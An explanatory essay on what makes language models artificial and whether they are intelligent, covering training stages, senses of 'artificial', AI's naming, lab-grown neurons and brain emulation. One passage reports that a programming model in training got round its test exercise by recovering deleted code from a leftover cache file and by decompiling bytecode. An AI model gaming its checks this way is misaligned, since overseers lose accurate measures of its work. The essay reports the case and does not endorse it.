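# What makes an intelligence artificial, and whether aggregated human knowledge counts as intelligence

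## The systems in question and the three questions asked of them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. It is also the research field, named in 1955, that builds such machines. The field's best-known products today are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network that is trained to predict text and then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A neural network is a very long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, whose result depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers.

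The best language models of late 2026 can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, work for long stretches as agents (systems that take actions on a computer as well as reply), and solve research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve. They do worse at open-ended work, where the quality of a result can't be checked quickly.

People disagree more about what such a system is than about what it can do. Some ask whether it is really artificial, since it learned most of what it can do from human writing. Others ask whether it is intelligent, or only a store of other people's intelligence. Still others ask whether its origin (how it came to be, who made it and what it learned from) affects the risks it poses. People easily conflate these three questions. Someone who regards a model as a digest of human writing may conclude that it is not truly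 artificial, not truly intelligent and not much of a threat, but each conclusion needs its own argument.

"Artificial" here means made by people on purpose. A pocket calculator is artificial, but nobody infers that it is therefore intelligent or dangerous. A crow that works out how to unlatch a box shows some intelligence, yet no one made the crow, and we can't tell from its cleverness whether a hand-reared crow would be safer to handle than a wild one. A parrot that lives in a kitchen may pick up the sound of the smoke alarm and repeat it until the family stops getting up for the real one. The risk comes directly from the sounds the parrot learned from, but it does not show that the parrot understands alarms or that anyone built the parrot.

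With language models the same questions are harder, because the answers depend on how people make them.

### Pretraining

The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training the company's larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, program code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers.

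A token is a piece of text that the model handles as a unit. It is often a whole short word, and sometimes a fragment of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of 200,000 tokens, which average just under five characters each in ordinary English text, including spaces. The software splits the number 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, so the pieces line up with millions, thousands and units.

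The adjustable numbers in the network are its parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them and uses 49 billion to process each token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training sets their values. They start as random numbers. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. The training program measures how far this forecast was from the actual next token, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

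The measure of the miss is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. Its unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/1024 costs 10 bits, and a token that the model had forecast with certainty costs nothing. Suppose the passage begins "The kettle began to" and the next word is "whistle". With invented probabilities, one step could look like this:

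| Possible next token | Probability before the step | Cost if it is the true token | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| boil | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.48 |
| whistle | 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 0.28 |
| sing | 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 0.05 |
| all others together | 0.20 | | 0.19 |

The loss on this token is 2 bits. After the training step, it would be 1.84 bits, because "whistle" has become more probable and the alternatives less so. A real step changes the prediction for any one passage far less, because it adjusts the model to a great many passages at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batches held up to 94.4 million tokens, so training on 33 trillion tokens took at least about 350,000 steps. Over all those steps, pretraining reduces the average surprisal. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text already contains them. If developers had to pay for labeling, none could afford to train on trillions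 of tokens.

Some of these forecasts require only simple word frequencies. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a model can learn from such frequencies that "morning" often follows "Good". The same training rule applies to predicting the number after "seventeen boxes of three make", but this requires something closer to arithmetic, at least if the sentence is new.

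### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, a model can continue text, but its continuations aren't always helpful. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of good answers written by people or other models. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on text chosen for this purpose.

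Reinforcement learning trains a model without examples to copy. The developers set a task and a way of scoring the result, the model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Scoring is easiest where a program can do it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from a company that makes programming software, describes one such task. An agent takes a working program with a large set of tests and deletes one feature so that everything else still runs. The model in training then has to write the missing feature again, and the tests score the result. Cursor used 25 times as many machine-made tasks for Composer 2.5 as for its predecessor.

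Essays and advice have no such tests. Developers used to collect large numbers of human ratings and train a second model to imitate the raters. DeepSeek largely gave this up for its V4 models. Instead, the model scores attempts itself against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Reinforcement learning improves both its scoring and its answers, so the company needs only a small set of human judgements. DeepSeek used these methods to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, and then trained a single final model to match the specialists' forecasts.

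Reinforcement learning now makes up very little of training by volume of text, but its share of the computing power can be far larger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models: 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in a middle stage, and 45 billion, or about 0.7 per cent of the total, in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. Text volume is a poor measure of trial-and-error training because much of the computing goes into producing attempts. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model, and that training after the pretraining stage used more computing power than pretraining. Composer is a specialised programming model, so this is probably towards the high end.

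The evidence about which stage of training the abilities come from has shifted within a short time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes an era of bigger pretraining from 2018 to 2023, when OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, followed by a turn to reinforcement learning as the gains from size dried up. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis go further, saying that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model, GPT-4o, and that all its gains for 18 months therefore came from later training.

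Progress in pretraining has picked up again since early 2026. OpenAI published the average surprisal of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own program code, which it had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this figure has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. The figure covers only the prediction of code, but it is measured on base models, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), concludes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. That may well be too strong for a model like Composer, but the faster fall in surprisal rules out the assumption that reinforcement learning has taken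 over from pretraining.

### Human text, human choices, and trial and error

A finished model's abilities come from human text, human choices, and trial and error, in proportions that differ from model to model.

Human text supplies concepts as well as facts, languages, styles and worked solutions. Lupyan and colleagues give the example of number words, which very few people could invent but almost everyone learns easily once they exist, and say that a vocabulary holds thousands of such ready-made abstractions. They conclude that the intelligence of language models depends on the mental work of countless people, and add that human intelligence does too. If they are right, dependence on other people's work does not by itself show that a system lacks intelligence, because people who learned to count at school also depend on such work and are still intelligent.

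People no longer write all of the training text. Sirovatka and colleagues report that the data company DatologyAI used language models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, mostly by rephrasing selected web pages, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. They do not state how much of this went into the 20-trillion-token mix used to train Trinity Large. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on model-written text, which their developers generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model of the same size (600 million parameters) trained on web pages gave no valid answers until it had further training, and even then it trailed by a wide margin. DeepSeek, by contrast, filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data to avoid the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from model output. Even fully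 model-written text derives indirectly from human writing, through both the seed articles and whatever the model that wrote it learned from.

Engineers make choices throughout a model's development, but they don't choose the value of any of the 1.6 trillion parameters. They decide how training will set those values: which text to include, how to split it into tokens, what counts as an error, which tasks to set and what to reward. Some of these decisions have specific aims. Trinity's developers split numbers into groups of three digits because earlier research had found that this improves arithmetic, and they raised the share of mathematics and code towards the end of pretraining. Many more decisions leave no trace in the finished model. Denain and Wu, of the research group Epoch AI, explain that the training run that produces a named model is only the last step, after experiments at various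 sizes, tests of competing ideas and models that are never released. This is also trial and error in the everyday sense, but it belongs with human choices because people judge the results and decide what to keep.

Reinforcement learning adds trial and error in the narrower sense: the model keeps behaviour because it scored well, whether or not anyone ever demonstrated it. This cannot easily start with an untrained network. DeepSeek's list has about 128,000 tokens, so a network that picked among them at random would produce a given three-token answer about once in two thousand trillion attempts, and until it did there would be no success to strengthen. Pretraining on human text makes reasonable attempts common enough for the scoring to work.

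Once trial-and-error training does work, the results can surprise the people who set the task. During the training of Composer 2.5, Cursor used agent-based monitoring tools to find and diagnose cases where the model got round the deleted-feature exercise. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the definition of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, turning a program's machine-readable form back into something like its source, to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. People invented decompiling and have written about it at length, so the model very likely learned the technique from human text. People also designed the exercise and left the cache file there by oversight. The model learned to use such means to get round the exercise through trial and error.

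## Artificial as fake and artificial as made by people

A language model is plainly artificial in the sense that people made it. Engineers built the training that set its parameters, though nobody wrote them by hand. "Artificial" can also mean fake. Sokolowski (1988), in *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, separates the two senses with everyday examples. Artificial flowers are only paper, and anyone who takes them for flowers is mistaken. People also make artificial light, as a substitute for daylight, but it is real light, and one can read by it.

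A car can illustrate both senses of "artificial". It moves only because people built it to move and release stored energy in it, but its motion is real. The imitation wood panelling inside it looks like wood from certain angles and in certain light, but it burns, bends, breaks and smells like plastic. The panelling is fake because it shares almost nothing with wood except its appearance. Being made by people can't be what makes it fake, since people made the whole car.

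The computer scientist William Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that a laboratory diamond has the physical and chemical properties of a mined one and differs only in how it came to be. Such a diamond is usually called "synthetic", and Rapaport thinks AI researchers are after synthetic intelligence, which is real intelligence that people make. Cubic zirconia is also manufactured and sparkles much like diamond, but it is an imitation because it is a compound of zirconium and oxygen, whereas diamond is carbon. Some lookalikes are natural, such as pyrite, an iron mineral that prospectors have often mistaken for gold. A thing can therefore be real or a lookalike whether or not people made it.

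| | Real instance of the kind | Only looks like the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | laboratory diamond, electric light | cubic zirconia, paper flower |
| Not made by people | mined diamond, daylight | pyrite that someone takes for gold |

A fake is also always a fake of some particular kind of thing. A paper flower is a fake flower but a real ornament. So to ask whether artificial intelligence is fake, we have to say what it would be a fake of. Rapaport gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. It really writes music, even if one dislikes the music or doubts that it sounds like Bach. Likewise, a language model really writes sentences, and the programs it writes really run, but people dispute whether it thinks.

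Whether a machine is really intelligent is harder to check than whether a lamp gives light. Sokolowski observes that nobody has to prove that planes fly, because we see them do it, whereas even with another person we can't always tell thought from recitation. An electronic calculator does remarkable things, but he thinks only someone fooled by it would credit it with an intelligence of its own. It displays the intelligence of its designers. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed that if a machine behaves intelligently, we must credit it with intelligence. Sokolowski replies that we see only part of a machine's behaviour, such as the answers on a screen, and that this partial view may be like the one angle from which paper flowers look real. The test has to be accompanied by some account of what intelligence is.

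Until there is such an account, one can at least examine machines in more ways. Laboratory scientists have a related problem with artefacts, which are results produced by the apparatus that a researcher might mistake for a natural phenomenon. Feher (1993), in *The Natural and the Artificial*, reports the philosopher Ian Hacking's rule that a result should be accepted as genuine if it stays the same when the experimental setup changes. Feher adds that the rule runs into trouble in quantum mechanics, where the kind of instrument determines what one can measure. It works well enough for imitation wood panelling, which a scratch reveals as fake. A tester can apply the same rule to a claim of machine intelligence by changing the problems, the format and the person who asks. Agents that act on a computer also provide much more evidence than Sokolowski had in 1988, since a program that an agent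 writes will run or crash regardless of what observers believe. These checks rule out many ways of being fooled, though they don't prove that the agent thinks.

### The name and its ambiguity

The field could have had a name without the awkward word "artificial". Turing wrote of "machine intelligence" and titled a 1948 paper "Intelligent Machinery". The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. Rapaport quotes two descriptions of the field from the proposal. It begins with the conjecture that researchers can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Towards the end, it instead describes the problem as making a machine behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a human.

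Both descriptions fit either sense of "artificial". A simulation of intelligence may be a mere imitation, and something we would call intelligent may not be intelligent. In 1968 Minsky redefined AI as the science of getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by men". Rapaport notes that Minsky's machines actually do these things, while the proposal's machines simulate intelligence or behave in ways we would call intelligent. Minsky's definition brings AI closer to artificial light, which is real light made by people, but not all the way, because a calculator also does sums that would require intelligence of a person.

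Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who presented a theorem-proving program called the Logic Theorist at the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, did not like the name "artificial intelligence". In a note on the phrase, Simon (1996) says he was not responsible for it. He thought someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had coined it, and says his own group preferred "complex information processing" or "simulation of cognitive processes". Simon noticed that the second was no better, because the dictionary gives "counterfeit" and "pretend" among the meanings of "simulate". "Complex information processing" avoids any suggestion of fakery, but only by leaving out intelligence. Simon concluded that it might be easier to "cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it", and expected that it would eventually become too familiar to attract "cheap rhetoric".

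Sokolowski's essay appeared in an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI. The editor, Stephen Graubard, opened his preface to the issue with how the name "artificial intelligence" had affected the field. He thought that without the name there would have been less incentive to start such a large research effort. He also thought it encouraged early researchers to exaggerate what was coming, which gave critics an easy target, and helped turn scattered researchers into a community with a sense of common purpose. Most of the harm in this account comes from the word "intelligence", which set expectations so high. Critics who wanted to say those expectations were unfounded could then read "artificial" as "fake".

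Simon's forecast has not held up in Washington. President Donald Trump asked for a new name for AI at a summit on the technology in July 2025, saying "I don't like anything that's artificial", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. On 29 September 2026 he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

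*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's stated reasoning that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". This supports dropping "artificial" only if the word means imitation. Trump drew the same contrast on 4 December when he said, "It's not artificial, it's super". But a system that outdid every human expert would still be artificial if engineers had built it, just as the light from a floodlight is artificial however bright it is.

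The new name has not changed the law. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the term covers what a federal statute already defines as AI: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone amends them. The definition does not refer to imitation or to who built the system. A program that forecasts electricity demand meets it, whereas people in the AI industry usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term.

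Usage is uneven so far. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using it. Giella found both terms on federal websites. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times further down the page.

### What counts as made on purpose

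According to Feher, the ancient Greek philosophers associated "natural" with something living and spontaneous, and "artificial" with something dead, soulless and inferior. She traces the sense of "artificial" as fake to Plato, who thought that everything people make imitates something genuine and is therefore worth less and slightly suspect morally.

Aristotle's typical artifact, by contrast, was the wheel. Nature does not provide wheels as a means of transport, so a wheel can't be a poor copy of a natural one. He distinguished artifacts from natural things by where their making starts. Natural things "have in themselves the source of their making", in the translation of the *Physics* that Feher quotes, while the source of an artifact lies outside it, in the maker. If a farmer drives green willow stakes into wet ground for a fence, the stakes may sprout leaves in spring. The willow grows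 by itself, but the fence gets longer only if somebody builds more of it.

Later thinkers rejected this distinction. René Descartes held that natural bodies and machines do not differ in principle, although an artisan's tubes, springs and wheels are big enough to see and nature's are mostly too small. Francis Bacon thought that people learn more about nature by working on it with the mechanical arts than by leaving it alone, so he saw no reason to rank knowledge of artifacts lower. Feher concludes that being made by people is the only feature of the artificial that survives all these changes of view. She calls "artefact" a genetic term, meaning that nobody can apply it correctly without knowing how the thing came about. She imagines a Martian zoologist who, lacking this knowledge, might list cars alongside cows and cats. She also mentions Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, whose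 plot depends on whether a "letter" has a sender or is a natural event.

Feher considers a definition that would depend less on an object's history. Under this definition, artificial structures are those that would very probably not arise by themselves in their surroundings, and so owe their existence to an intelligent being that can plan and predict. Improbability is not enough by itself, since silk is also unlikely to form a spider's web by chance. The definition therefore depends on the intelligent planner, so we still have to ask who made the thing and why.

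If artificiality is a fact about a thing's history, it can't by itself determine what the thing can do. Suppose a fault in a data centre scrambled an unused disk and, by chance, left on it the same 1.6 trillion numbers that make up DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nobody would have made this second model on purpose, so it would not be artificial, but it would respond to every question just as DeepSeek's model does. If someone's only reason for denying that DeepSeek's model understands anything is that it is artificial, that reason does not apply to the accidental one. Rapaport quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson making a similar point about people. Davidson said that finding out his best friend had hatched from an egg would probably not change his opinion that the friend could think.

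A thing's history can still be good evidence about it. If a flower came from a paper factory, we can be fairly sure it won't wilt, but only because we know what the factory makes its flowers from. Anyone who argues that a model is unintelligent because it is artificial similarly needs to explain what engineers put into it or left out that would make it unintelligent.

### Hard cases

"Made by people on purpose" can be hard to apply to particular things. A carpenter who saws a plank to make a shelf knowingly and unavoidably makes sawdust too. But the carpenter's purpose is the shelf, so the sawdust is a by-product and not artificial in the sense used here, although it is hardly natural either. If a factory presses the same sawdust into chipboard, the board is an artifact.

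People also shaped dog breeds, although nobody assembles a dog. Over many generations, breeders chose which dogs would mate, often with a clear picture of the animal they wanted. A whippet has its shape because people wanted fast dogs, but each puppy grows by itself. A living thing that human purpose brought about but that does its own growing is called a "biofact". Biofacts can have by-products too. Breeders of flat-faced dogs wanted the face, and breathing trouble came with it.

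Seedless grapes depend on people more for their survival than for their design. In the old varieties, the lack of seeds arose by chance mutation. Growers liked it and planted cuttings, and they have had to keep doing so because a vine without proper seeds has little chance of spreading by seed. The vine is natural by Aristotle's test, since it roots and fruits from a source within itself. Judged by purpose, it is at least partly artificial, since there would be no vineyards of it if people had not wanted them.

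Feher sorts such cases into classes. She counts cars as artificial products, and farm cows and domestic cats as natural things that people produce artificially. She puts the zedonk, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, in a mixed class with trimmed trees and mules, and says that both the procedure and the result there are artificial. A few pages earlier, however, she describes zedonks as artificially produced but "otherwise natural", like the heavy elements that physicists make. I would not put much weight on the exact borders of the classes, since she classifies the same animal in two ways. It is more informative to say which features of a thing people aimed at and which came about without them.

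In vitro fertilisation is deliberate: a clinic joins egg and sperm outside the body, using a good deal of equipment. If bringing something about on purpose were enough to make it artificial, the resulting child would be artificial, but so would every child whose parents planned to have one. The definition must therefore also require that the maker has some idea of the thing to be made and shapes the thing to fit it. Parents and doctors intend that there should be a child, but they don't work out what a child is or how one grows. Rapaport accordingly counts human reproduction as a purely natural way of creating an intelligent agent, and adds that it teaches us nothing about how cognition works.

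People who train a network have an idea of the result they want, such as a system that answers questions or repairs programs. They set up the training accordingly, without specifying the network's inner workings. In 1976 Newell and Simon wrote that programs are not black boxes but "artifacts that have been designed", which we can open up and look inside. Rapaport says that present machine-learning programs, by contrast, are to some extent self-designed, and opaque for that reason. A trained network can still be an artifact, because an artifact does not need a full design. Bread is an artifact even though the baker, who chooses the flour, the yeast and the time in the oven, does not decide where each bubble will go.

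By Aristotle's test, a network is a clearer artifact than a seedless grape, although the comparison with yeast, which is alive, might suggest that it is more like a biofact. A neglected vine still puts out shoots and heals its cuts. A network's parameters change only while a training program changes them, and people wrote and started that program. Stored on a disk, the finished network does nothing. An agent at work is less clear-cut because it chooses its own next step once someone has given it a task, but its parameters normally stay as training left them.

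Calling the network artificial as a whole does not mean that people intended every feature of it. Cursor's engineers wanted Composer 2.5 to reimplement deleted features, but its habit of recovering them from a leftover cache file was an unwanted by-product of training. A language model may well contain more such by-products than most artifacts, because its makers specify so little of it directly. In a 1990 passage that Rapaport also quotes, Davidson foresaw an extreme case in which engineers might copy the circuitry of a person's nervous system into a computer by a method that gave them no insight into why the result had thoughts, or seemed to.

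A language model is artificial even though it learned most of what it can do from human writing. A wool coat is likewise an artifact even though sheep grew the wool, because somebody cut and sewed it. Human writing, unlike wool, is not a natural material. Sokolowski points out that thinking is already somewhat artificial once it is written down. People can still read a neon sign that says "Hotel" after whoever put it up has left. He places writing between the brain and the computer, and describes artificial intelligence as setting in motion the thinking that writing embodies. A model that learns from text is thus an artifact made with the help of other artifacts. Whether the thinking in it belongs to the writers or to the system is a question about its intelligence and does not affect whether it is artificial.

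The hardest case is a model that other models build. Models already do some of this work when they rephrase web pages for training, score answers against rubrics and pass on their predictions to a successor, but so far the results fit the definition. Cars welded by robots are still made by people on purpose, because people wanted cars and set up the robots to build them. The same is true of a model as long as people decide that it should exist and what it should be like. If they leave more of those decisions to other models, their purpose will account for less of the result.

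The most extreme case would be a model that trains another without anyone having asked for it. Feher defines the artificial more widely, as whatever an intelligent being makes intentionally, so a Martian's tools would count. The new model would be artificial in this sense if the model that trained it had intentions of its own, but some philosophers think no artifact can have them. If they are right, the new model would be a by-product of human activity. Nobody would call it natural, but under the narrower definition it would not be artificial in either case, because no person made it on purpose.

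### Whether to keep the distinction

So many cases fall in between that one might give up the distinction between natural and artificial. In *The naturalness of artificial intelligence from the evolutionary perspective*, Havlík (2018) asks whether AI is unnatural and therefore dangerous to humanity, or a continuation of people's natural creativity. He concludes that, from an evolutionary point of view that does not put humans at the centre, the distinction disappears and a single process creates intelligence.

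Havlík's argument is partly right. People evolved, their habit of making things evolved with them, and it would be hard to say when nature stopped and artifice began. But a difference can be real even if it arose gradually. Havlík describes evolution as blind, meaning that no intention directs it towards a particular form. Dog breeders and engineers do have intentions, and that is what "on purpose" means, wherever the intentions came from. His argument is stronger against the inference in his opening question. If machine intelligence and ours are products of one long process, anyone who expects danger from machine intelligence needs a better reason than that it is "unnatural".

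Jan Romportl keeps the distinction but bases it on language. In a 2015 definition that Havlík quotes, the natural is what "defies being captured by language", and the artificial is anything whose essence language fully determines. By this definition, a payroll program that someone wrote line by line is wholly artificial, since its code specifies everything it does. A trained network would count as largely natural, because nobody can yet put into words what most of its parameters contribute. Havlík objects that this distinction depends on how much our language can describe, which changes all the time. His objection seems fair, since a network should not turn from natural to artificial because researchers have published a good description of it.

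Romportl's definition does capture a difference that a definition by origin misses. People made both the payroll program and the network on purpose, but they can state the rules of only the payroll program. It seems better to call the network opaque, as Rapaport does, and to use "artificial" only for how a thing came about. Then we can say without contradiction that a network is wholly artificial and that its makers don't know how it works.

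Another reason to keep the distinction is that artificial things tend to become less like their natural models as they improve. People who reproduce a natural object have to decide what matters most about it. Designers of artificial hearts choose pumping and leave out much of the rest. They use materials that the body doesn't, and may improve the pump by adding parts that a living heart doesn't have. Aircraft similarly have engines and fixed wings instead of muscles and feathers. Neural networks are named after nerve cells, but they can be trained by predicting 33 trillion tokens, which is not how any brain learns.

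A fake improves by becoming more like the real thing, as a paper flower does, but a lamp can improve without looking more like the sun. What counts as an improvement in a language model depends on the stage of training. Pretraining rewards the model for matching what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards it for passing tests, whether or not a person would have used the same method. In this respect, a language model starts out more like the paper flower and ends up more like the lamp. Even pretraining may produce more than a likeness, though, because predicting some text well takes something like arithmetic.

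## Whether the material matters

People often call a system artificial because of the material it runs on, its substrate, whatever its history. On the substrate account, an intelligence is artificial if it does not run on living tissue. This is close to ordinary usage. The philosopher Eric Olson (2019) writes in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" normally means electronic intelligence and does not cover a biological intelligence that somebody created, such as Frankenstein's monster.

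On the substrate account, whether an intelligence is called artificial depends on its material, but a silicon intelligence can be as real as ours. The claim that only living tissue can think is much stronger. An engineer could call a chess computer artificial because it is electronic and still believe that it thinks. Someone who believes that only living tissue can think could still call a laboratory-grown brain artificial because people grew it.

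Rapaport quotes a thought experiment about visitors from space whose mathematics and poetry impress us, but who turn out to have only "a seething mixture of gases" inside. It is meant to show that thinking does not require brain cells. It is also a problem for the substrate account, which would have to call the visitors artificial although nobody made them. Laboratories now provide more realistic test cases.

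### Neurons that play video games

Researchers have connected cultured neurons to simulated worlds for decades. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes early cultures that controlled a simulated animal, and others that learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) report the best-known experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They grew neurons on chips covered with electrodes and had them play Pong, the arcade game in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Some chips carried about 800,000 cells from the brains of mouse embryos, and others carried about a million human cells derived from stem cells.

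Eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position to the cells through which electrode pulsed and how fast. Software recorded activity elsewhere on the chip and moved the paddle up or down depending on where the cells fired. Nothing made the cells favor hitting the ball over missing it, so the experimenters needed a substitute for reward. They based it on the free energy principle, a theory that nervous systems act to keep their input predictable. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

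The team compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen across 399 sessions. In the control sessions, the paddle followed random noise, readings from a chip with no cells on it, or a live culture that received no information about the ball. Only the mouse and human cultures that received this information made longer rallies over time. The human cultures started worse than the random noise and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures.

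The team ran a further 486 sessions to test the feedback. After a miss, some cultures received the unpredictable stimulation, some received silence before the ball restarted, and for others the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures with unpredictable stimulation improved significantly, so information about the ball was not enough by itself. This result fits the free energy principle, though the team calls the evidence inconclusive.

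The cultures seemed to start learning afresh in each session and showed no robust improvement over several days. Kagan and colleagues define the "sentience" in the paper's title as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require the cells to feel anything.

By 2026 the tasks had become harder. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) describes mouse brain organoids, pieces of laboratory-grown tissue smaller than a peppercorn, that learned to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. When performance stopped improving, a reinforcement learning program chose which neurons to stimulate. The organoids met the researchers' standard for a win 46 per cent of the time with this training, compared with 4.5 per cent when the training signals were random. After 45 minutes' rest, their performance had returned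 to its starting level.

Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment, has also had about 200,000 human neurons play the shooting game Doom. They play better than random firing would, but they die often. In Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, the computer scientist Steve Furber says that scientists don't fully understand how the neurons do it. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, a programmer paired the cells with a standard learning algorithm, and the pair outperformed the algorithm by itself. The cells therefore probably contribute something, but much of the skill may be in the software.

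People grew the Pong player's neurons, put them on a chip and chose the game, but on the substrate account the player is not artificial, because its neurons are alive. Kagan and colleagues call it "synthetic biological intelligence", and it is synthetic in the way a laboratory diamond is. Each cell is a biofact, since it grows and forms connections by itself, but people made the player as a whole on purpose. The Doom player is an even harder case for the substrate account, which would need a rule for systems that are part tissue and part software.

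### Emulated brains

A brain emulation is the opposite case, because it runs on silicon but evolution produced its design. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation can match what the original does by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

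Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If the model were asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

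Nobody is close to emulating a person. The most advanced part of the work is making connectomes, which are maps of which neurons connect to which. By late 2025 there were complete connectomes of a millimetre-long worm and of the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was about the same size, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording a brain at work is harder than mapping a dead one, and no one had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm.

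In 2026 a new map covered a male fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, over 166,000 neurons in all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of its visual input.

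A connectome leaves out much of what a working model needs. It gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong or fast they are, or how each neuron responds to its input. Mineault describes a simple model from 2024 that fills these gaps crudely, by giving every neuron the same threshold and timing and multiplying the number of contacts in each connection by one brain-wide constant to set its strength. Even this model produces some simple fly behaviour, so the wiring must account for a good deal. But The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* points out that most published models have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

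A virtual animal that moves convincingly is weak evidence of emulation. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and showed it controlling a simulated body. Its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks later, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also drive a fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training that fitted the network to the body, not from the worm's wiring.

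A finished emulation would be artificial in both its material and its origin, but an emulated fly would still have far more in common with a biological fly than with a chess program.

| | Runs on | Made by people on purpose | Where the design came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | living tissue | no | evolution |
| Neurons playing Pong | living tissue on a chip | yes, though the cells grow by themselves | evolution for the cells, engineers for the set-up |
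| Emulated fly | silicon | yes | evolution |
| Chess program | silicon | yes | programmers |
| Language model | silicon | yes | engineers and training |

### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Whether anything running on silicon could think is a separate dispute. Philosophers called functionalists believe that thinking can be done with any material that does the right job. Olson compares this to keeping time, which a clock can do with gears, sand, water or electronics, as long as it changes at regular intervals and keeps count.

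John Searle published the best-known argument against this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering, but Searle still understands no Chinese. He argues that he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

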